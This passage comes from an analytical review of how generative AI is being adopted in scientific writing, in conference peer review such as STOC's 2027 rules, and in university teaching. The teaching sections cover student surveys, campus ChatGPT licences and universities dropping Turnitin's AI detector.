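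Evidence on other fields is patchier. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that vocabulary shifted most in computer science and least in mathematics, where formal notation leaves less room for change. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that writing in engineering and computer science changed quickly in 2023, while psychology showed no significant change until 2024. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that 15.3 per cent of abstracts in those fields were LLM-assisted in 2024 and 26.9 per cent in 2025. Those estimates use the older gap method, so they don't show that engineers use AI less than biomedical researchers.

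The choice of method can affect estimates more than the field does. Estimates for all sciences in 2024 ranged from 7 to 16 per cent, well below the new biomedical figures for that year. Two other teams studied the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and arrived at 18 and 35 per cent. Both teams had generated sample text with chatbots to learn how AI writes, and Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts and models they chose.

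Every estimate of AI use based on word frequencies depends on a guess about how people would have written without AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) uses 2022 as a check, since hardly any abstracts from that year could have involved ChatGPT and any excess must be a false alarm. No such check exists for 2025. By then, some authors may have begun to imitate the AI prose they had read, while others were avoiding words associated with it. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, partly because newer models use it less. Tracking that word alone would have wrongly suggested that scientists were abandoning AI.

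A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate could change if people imitate AI's style. Suppose 95 per cent of papers contain a marker word and the old trend predicts 50 per cent. The estimated share of papers written with AI help is then 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90 per cent. If people have picked up the style, so that 70 per cent of papers would contain such a word even without AI, the share is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 83 per cent. Even a large change in human vocabulary therefore lowers the estimate only modestly. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley also found that over 70 per cent of respondents used these models for help with writing. It seems safe to say that most biomedical papers had some AI help by the end of 2025, though the figure could be 80 per cent rather than 89.

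Scholars can use AI tools widely in writing without changing their research. Bekkerman and colleagues found that most earlier trends in papers' structure, technical vocabulary and range of topics continued after 2022. Much of an apparent narrowing of biomedical topics came from standard wording about licences and authors' roles. Of the 14,484 words the team tested for a change, 1,066, or about 7 per cent, had shifted. The team calls this negligible, but it understates the share by comparing the shifted words with tens of millions of words, most of which it did not test.

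### Following the same researchers over time

Word patterns in papers give yearly totals of AI use. Like the monthly counts of scribe users in Spain, these totals can miss people who stop, because new users replace them in the count. It is also hard to tell from word patterns who used AI, since most papers have several authors.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares scientists who use AI with those who don't. *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the AI users published three times as many papers, received five times as many citations and reached leadership roles sooner. But "AI" here includes early machine learning methods, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots.

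They are also weak evidence that AI caused the success. Well-funded groups can afford both more AI and more staff. The way users are counted can also create a link between AI use and the number of papers a scientist publishes. If one paper with AI is enough to make someone a user, and 5 per cent of all papers involve AI, a scientist with three papers has a 14 per cent chance of counting as a user. One with 30 papers has a 79 per cent chance, even if AI helped neither of them.

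To learn about lasting use, researchers would need to question the same scientists every few months, including those who had stopped using AI tools. With permission, they could link the answers to records from several AI companies, so that scientists who switched products would not be counted as having stopped.

### NASSS and a tool for reviewing evidence

Branney, Marques and Norris (2024), in *Applying the Non-adoption, Abandonment, Scale-up, Spread and Sustainability (NASSS) framework*, applied the seven NASSS domains to a research tool, the Human Behaviour-Change Project's AI system for extracting findings from reports of trials on changing behaviour. The project aims to find out what works, for whom, in what setting and why. When they assessed the system, it was still a prototype, with pilots on reports about smoking and physical activity.

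They worked from published papers, the project's website and its public files. They could not answer some of the NASSS questions because the project had not specified which organisations would use the system. The project planned separate versions for the public, practitioners and policymakers. Researchers can examine the budget and staffing of a hospital that buys a tool, but a free research website may have no buyer. Without one, the organisation domain, where studies using NASSS most often find barriers, is the hardest to assess.

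Branney and colleagues also found the system complex because it depends on other systems, and they advise planning for the failure of any of these. They recommend replacing "patient" with "end user" and "condition" with "behaviour". "Behaviour" suits a stop-smoking programme but fits a tool for reviewing evidence less well. Reviews are often difficult because of the state of the trial reports, which can be messy even when everyone understands the behaviour.

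The assessment was worthwhile as a planning exercise, and the advice to do it while writing the grant application is sensible. It doesn't test whether complexity predicts failure, because nobody was using the finished system yet. But because it was done before the launch, it could serve as a forecast if someone later measures use.

Another proposal, *Automating Evidence Synthesis in Implementation Science* (Zary, 2025), uses a framework with four phases (exploration, preparation, implementation and sustainment) and recommends how people and AI should divide the work in each. It cites studies in which automation cut the time for screening articles by 50 to 90 per cent, but leaves testing the plan to future pilots.

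### How a conference changed its rules

Peer review is one of the later stages of a discipline's work. If AI lets an author write a paper in a week instead of a year, it does not shorten the reviewers' work by as much. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, lists sustaining peer review among the problems that AI agents create.

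The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field that publishes much of its best work at conferences. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for 2027 writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. It feared too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. It therefore adopted several rules:

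- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names and post the paper publicly before the deadline.
- At least one author appears in a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. Without a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.
- Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. Reviewers may use it too, with the authors' consent.

This is mutual adaptation by a discipline rather than a firm. The committee can't control which tools authors use, so it changed what they have to show. Scholars who never use AI also have the extra work of recording a video.

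Submissions to STOC rose despite the limit. The conference had received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, but its public list showed 1,665 in November 2026. Submissions also rose by 50 per cent at one theory conference and 66 per cent at another, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. AI is the obvious explanation, although the counts alone can't prove it. There might have been even more submissions to STOC without the limit.

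Not everyone can give the videos equal attention. Watching all 1,665, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members if only one person watched each video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* therefore don't require reviewers to watch them, but do let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This could penalise a good mathematician who is a bad speaker.

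The conference's guidance on disclosure is slightly inconsistent. In its explanation, the committee expects everyone to disclose fully and suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI, even if none was used. The call for papers exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to grammar or clarity. Such edits are a likely source of the marker words that researchers count to estimate AI use, so a field could have high estimates and few disclosures even if everyone followed the rules.

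The committee calls the rules experiments, but it introduced them all at once, so it will be hard to tell which one made a difference. If FOCS, a second theory conference, keeps its old format, researchers could roughly compare the quality of papers and talks at the two conferences. FOCS members discussed changes at a meeting in November 2026, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are collecting views through the *FOCS community survey* until January 2027.

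### Reporting standards for implementation research

Implementation researchers now face the same problem in their own work. Fontaine, Michie and colleagues (2026), in *AI Methods for Implementation Science (AIM-IS)*, plan a framework, a practical toolkit and a reporting standard for using AI in tasks such as coding interviews about barriers, screening articles for a review and tracking how staff adapt a programme. The group includes people who have built such tools. Michie, for example, was the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Human Behaviour-Change Project.

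The work has five phases. The team will review published uses of AI, interview researchers, practitioners and community members, and draft the standard. Experts will then rate and revise it over several rounds, and intended users will try it out. So far the team has published only the plan.

Its basic unit is a use of AI rather than a model, and each use is defined by the AI capability, the task, the people involved and the stage of the work. This is sensible because the same chatbot might summarise interviews well and find references badly. But the report should also include the model's version and the dates of use, because without them nobody can tell whether a later update would have changed the results.

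The plan excludes "generic productivity uses". Under the new standard, a researcher would have to report using a chatbot to code 40 interviews, but probably not using one only to polish the article.

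## University teaching: students, teachers and rules that change together

One course may allow students to polish essays with a chatbot while another forbids it. Many of these rules came after students had begun using chatbots, and students, teachers and universities have been adjusting to one another since.

### Students first, universities later

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Contractor and Reyes found in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) that more than 80 per cent of students at one selective American college had adopted generative AI within two years of that release.

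The clearest trend comes from an annual survey of undergraduates in Britain by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) compares the answers that 1,054 full-time students gave in December 2025 with those from earlier editions.

| What students reported | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in at least one way this academic year | 66% | 92% | 95% |
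| Had ever used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| Had ever put AI-generated text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Their university provides AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| Their university encourages them to use AI | not reported | 28% | 37% |
| Assessment has changed a lot because of AI | different wording | 56% | 65% |

In the 2024 edition, two-thirds of students used AI, but only 9 per cent said their university provided it. CFIR and NASSS mostly assume that an organisation decides first, but British students did not wait for their universities to decide, so most cannot have needed university support to start using AI.

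The figures for assessed work are weak evidence of lasting use, because the question covers anything a student has ever done and so counts people who have since stopped. A computer science student in California told NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) that she had used chatbots for coding until she noticed they had become a crutch. She would still count as a user under this question. The latest edition also added options, including using AI to search the internet, which 36 per cent chose. These additions may explain part of the rise from 89 to 94 per cent. (HEPI (2025) originally gave the 2025 figure as 88 per cent.) In answer to another question, 13 per cent said they rarely used generative AI.

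Support from universities has grown but lags behind what students want. Half think their university should provide AI tools, and 38 per cent say their university does. The latter figure may be an overestimate, because most of those who named a tool named ChatGPT, and some may have meant only that they were allowed to use the free version. While 68 per cent believe AI skills are essential, 48 per cent say their teachers help them develop them for their careers.

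Teachers have taken up AI as well. The California State University system surveyed its students and employees in autumn 2025. Its report, *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), found that 59 per cent of the teaching staff who replied used AI regularly and 55 per cent used it to develop course materials. Of the students who replied, 53 per cent used it regularly, while 95 per cent of all respondents had used at least one AI tool. The survey drew 94,060 replies, but only about 17 per cent of students replied, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

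### What the licence figures count

Campus licences came later. Arizona State University made an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and Cal State followed in February 2025. Campus Technology's *California State University Launches Systemwide ChatGPT Edu Deployment* (2025) describes the Cal State deployment as the largest of ChatGPT anywhere. ChatGPT Edu is a version for universities with higher usage limits and stronger data protection.

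Cal State's first contract with OpenAI cost $17 million for 18 months. EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the new one costs $13 million a year for three years and covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 employees. That is about $24 a year for each person covered, whether or not they use the software.

According to Torres (2026), in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*, roughly 47 per cent had activated their accounts. Activation is closest to first use and doesn't show who came back. In the survey, 84 per cent of students said they used ChatGPT, but NPR reports that only about a quarter of these, or about 21 per cent of all respondents, used the university's version. The vast majority used the free one. Most of these students could therefore keep working the same way if Cal State cancelled its contract,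 and Cal State could keep paying for years without learning much about what they do.

The survey summary gives no reasons, but some students may not know about the licence, while others may prefer an account that holds their old conversations or one their university doesn't manage. Few people seem to have completed the voluntary training. Ground News' *Cal State Struck a Surprise Deal with OpenAI* puts completion at 0.7 per cent of students and 16 per cent of teaching staff, though it is a news aggregator's summary and so a weak source.

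At the University of South Carolina, the problem was too much use. *USC among top college users of ChatGPT, renews OpenAI contract for $2.5M* (States Newsroom, 2026) reports that students and staff used 30 million credits in a school year, 30 times the amount in the contract. The university has since introduced limits. But credits do not measure how many people use a tool. UC Davis tells its users that premium functions, such as coding help and advanced models, may consume credits, so a few heavy users could account for much of the total.

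Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT outpaces Microsoft Copilot in US campus adoption* (2025) reports that people on 20 campuses used ChatGPT more than 14 million times in September 2025. The average was 176 times per user, which implies about 80,000 users. A rate of use cannot be calculated without the number of licences on those campuses, and one month of data from the start of the academic year cannot show whether use lasted.

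OpenAI, which sells campus licences, says that people who have them use ChatGPT in more advanced ways than people with free accounts, and that students' use became more advanced over time. Its comparison of licensed and free users has the same weakness as Permanente's comparison of heavy and light scribe users. A student who seeks out the university's version probably already has demanding work to do with it.

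### Frameworks without logs, and logs without frameworks

Universities have traditionally improved teaching by testing a method, then spreading it. In *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) argue that generative AI is an "arrival technology" that does not fit this "adoption logic" because it entered classrooms before there was enough evidence on how to teach with it. The HEPI figures support this order of events. However, a university can still test particular uses of AI and spread the ones that work, so the older approach may apply to a well-designed assignment, if not to ChatGPT itself.

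Much of the research that applies existing frameworks to universities uses acceptance models or diffusion theory and collects data only once. *Faculty acceptance and use of generative artificial intelligence in their practice*, for example, draws on TAM in a survey of 208 teachers at a private Mexican university. *Faculty Goal Orientation, Technology Perceptions, and the Adoption of GenAI* (Manning, 2026) uses beliefs about technology from UTAUT to study how teachers' goals relate to their adoption of AI.

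Song (2026), in *Still emerging*, surveyed staff and students at one institution, using the ideas of reinvention and facilitating conditions. Students were more positive than staff and thought they had the support they needed, but they mainly used AI to improve their language and produce text. Staff varied so much in expertise that many would have struggled to recognise a good educational use. Under UTAUT, the students' confidence in their support would count as favourable to use, but the model does not measure what they use AI for, which may be the least educational part of the work.

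Like the one-off surveys of clinicians, these surveys cannot show whether intentions lead to use or who stops later. Acceptance models are meant to explain why some people use a tool and others don't, so they can explain little when about 95 per cent of students use AI. Researchers would learn more by asking what students use it for and when they choose not to.

Logs from AI tools built for courses give better evidence of behaviour. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) analyses an AI tutor in 200 classes at ten institutions, with 11,406 enrolments by 10,629 students. It uses data from spring 2025, the semester after the launch, to avoid use driven by initial curiosity, and finds that engagement varied widely. But the sample contains only the institutions with the highest adoption, and the 20 classes with the highest adoption at each. Like Cleveland Clinic's figure for "established users",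 the results therefore describe places where the tool had already caught on.

*Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) covers only 48 students. In its logs, half the students had fewer than ten interactions with the tool, one had 62, and use rose sharply around deadlines and exams. Measuring lasting use in a quiet month would therefore make it look as if students had abandoned the tool. The logs also left out ChatGPT and other outside products, so a student who stopped using the course tool may have switched to one of those.

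Few of these studies follow people for long. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites one that followed 21 British computer science students for four weeks. Some wrote more specific prompts and became more critical of the answers, while others kept relying on the answers passively. The 2026 paper asked 313 students to recall how their skills had developed, which is much less reliable than measuring those skills at two points in time.

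*Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) is a more promising source. It reports the first results of a multi-year survey of students at Dartmouth College and across the United States. If later rounds survey the same students, they could show who reduces their use and why. But a student's academic use still ends with the degree, so to study lasting use, researchers would have to follow each student until graduation and also check whether the next intake uses AI in the same way.

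### How the essay changes everyone's work

An essay written at home used to show a teacher what a student could produce and, indirectly, that the student had done the thinking. With a chatbot, a student can produce the essay without doing the thinking. HEA (2025), from Ireland's Higher Education Authority, describes pressure on universities to revisit assessment that over-rewards the finished work and gives too little evidence of how the student produced it.

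Students changed first. In the HEPI survey, 61 per cent had used AI to explain concepts for assessed work and 25 per cent had edited AI-generated text before including it. Some students who didn't use AI also changed how they wrote. One described the anxiety of avoiding certain words in case an essay "might flag up as AI", much as some scholars now avoid words associated with chatbots. In FRAME's terms, the student modified the essay in reaction to a detector rather than to improve it.

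Teachers responded by changing the tasks. Jennifer Trainor, who teaches English at San Francisco State University, told NPR that her students brainstorm and draft by hand in class. They may then use AI to edit, but must reflect on what it changed. Students still practise the skills she wants them to learn, and they get to try the tool. But handwritten drafting takes up class time, and students who write slowly by hand may do worse than before.

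Redesigning assessments can also produce new complaints. A few students in the HEPI survey said AI had made their exams or assignments harder, including for students who did not use it. One said they would rather have no AI and "more manageable assignments".

Distrust among students adds to the pressure. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that students reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves, and that graded work done outside class seemed increasingly unfair. Students may be understating their own misuse, overestimating their peers', or both. Believing that cheating is widespread could encourage students to cheat, but only 14 per cent of students in the HEPI survey said other students' use made them more likely to use AI.

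Studies differ on whether rules affect how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students intended to use AI less under stricter policies, although many lacked information about the rules. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *Trained to stop learning*, conclude that the design of assessment, not AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or just to produce work. Both can be right, since a ban may reduce how much students use AI without changing what they use it for. But the intentions reported by Contractor and Reyes are weak evidence, because students have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they would obey a ban.

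### Universities that switched off AI detection

Many universities first tried to protect essay assignments with software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The best-known detector came from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker they already used.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026 and kept the plagiarism checker. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, explains the decision to teachers. He first notes that it brings the university into line with others such as Berkeley and Michigan State, an example of the pressure to match similar organisations that CFIR lists in the outer setting. He then gives three further reasons:

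- Turnitin claims that it wrongly flags 1 to 2 per cent of human writing, and other studies put the rate higher, especially for neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language.
- False accusations were causing distress and anger. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended without a finding against the student because the detector's result was the only evidence.
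- Only instructors could see the result, so students could not raise a problem with it in advance.

Davis calculates that a 1 per cent error rate would mean about 1,485 wrongly flagged pieces of work among the 148,547 that the university checked in autumn 2024. That estimate is too high, because the error rate applies only to work that people wrote themselves. If half the submissions had contained AI text, about 740 would have been wrongly flagged, which would still put many students under false suspicion in one term.

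The chance that a flagged student is innocent also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 80 of them and nine honest ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 16 of them and about ten honest ones, so nearly four flags in ten are wrong.

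The hearing results show only that the evidence against a third of the accused was too weak, not that they were innocent. That is reason enough for a university to stop relying on such evidence. Davis also told teachers that the university would continue to forbid cases based solely on any detector, and urged them to redesign their assessments. This is de-implementation with a replacement, though redesigning assessments takes far more work than reading a detector's percentage score.

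Other universities also stopped using Turnitin's AI detector, for overlapping reasons. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias, cost and the university's own tests, in which the detector more than once marked human writing as entirely AI-generated. Curtin University in Australia disabled the detector from January 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) emphasises trust and secure assessment, and its guide for teachers assumes that nobody can reliably detect or prohibit AI in unsupervised work.

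Colorado State University declined Turnitin's AI writing detector at launch. According to its *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*, teachers could not have turned off the score, and the university would have had to follow the supplier's timetable. Adding a detector to software a university already uses is another case of a supplier changing the tool.

The University of Melbourne has kept its detector, and its *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free products and that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation. This is a reasonable defence if staff follow the procedure. WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* describes what can happen when they don't. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 per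 cent involving AI, and some students waited months for a decision. The university calls the figures substantially overstated, but says it dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation.

These universities found it easier to drop a poor tool than did the hospitals that kept the first sepsis model. The tool's errors were visible because accused students complained and hearing boards kept records. An unnecessary sepsis alert mostly takes up some of a nurse's time, and few people would record it.

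### Central rules or departmental ones

The University of California (UC), a separate system from Cal State, recently moved from local decisions about AI to a central licence. In September 2026, it had no single AI product and no compulsory system-wide rules, according to Farzan's *CSU went all-in on AI* (2026). At Davis, people requested ChatGPT licences individually and charged them to a university account. In November, UC announced a system-wide agreement with OpenAI. The agreement costs $1.2 million a year according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), less than a tenth of what Cal State pays.

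Supporters of central licences mainly cite fairness and privacy. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at one of Cal State's campuses, told NPR that without a licence, richer students buy the better version. He and Nik Janos have also argued that a university product protects sensitive data. In the HEPI survey, 59 per cent of students from better-off households used AI to generate text, compared with 51 per cent of other students. Free versions exist, so money can't fully explain this gap. A licence can also help only the students who use it, and most ChatGPT users at Cal State had stayed with the free version.

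Opponents at Cal State point to $144 million in budget cuts and say a general chatbot is unsuited to work that needs reliable sources. At UC, teachers warned that the deal could signal "endorsement" of AI "in all courses", according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026). There is little evidence of such an effect. In the HEPI survey, 14 per cent of students said encouragement from their university made them more likely to use AI, though people may not notice what influences them.

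The case for consistency is stronger for rules than for licences. Among Cal State teachers who replied to the survey, 18 per cent forbade AI, 22 per cent discouraged it, 28 per cent were neutral, 19 per cent encouraged it and 6 per cent required it. If a student takes four courses and each teacher's approach is independent of the others, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one forbids AI while another encourages or requires it. The Cal State Student Association says that such differences cause "confusion, fear, and mistrust". Although 68 per cent of teachers put an AI statement in their syllabus, each statement covers only one course.

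The same use of AI can help in one subject and defeat the purpose of another, which gives departments a good argument against a single ban. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that AI's perceived value and harm varied widely by discipline, and Contractor and Reyes found larger differences in adoption between fields than between demographic groups. In the HEPI survey, 25 per cent of arts and humanities students thought AI-generated work would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 41 per cent in the social sciences.

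Departmental rules would also remove much of the confusion for students who take nearly all their courses in one subject, as many do in Britain. They would do less for American students, who often take courses in several departments in their first years.

None of this evidence compares similar universities under different rules, so it cannot show which arrangement leads to better learning. It does suggest that universities should set some rules centrally and leave others to departments. The standard of proof for misconduct should be the same across a university, because a student's chance of a fair hearing should not depend on her subject. Data protection and contracts also benefit from central control. Departments are better placed to decide which tasks allow AI, provided they use common labels. Davis points teachers to the University of Sydney, which separates assessments secured against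 AI from those that are not.

Teachers will have to explain even a good system to new students every autumn. A third of British university students say they had not used generative AI at school, and those who had may have learned under different rules.
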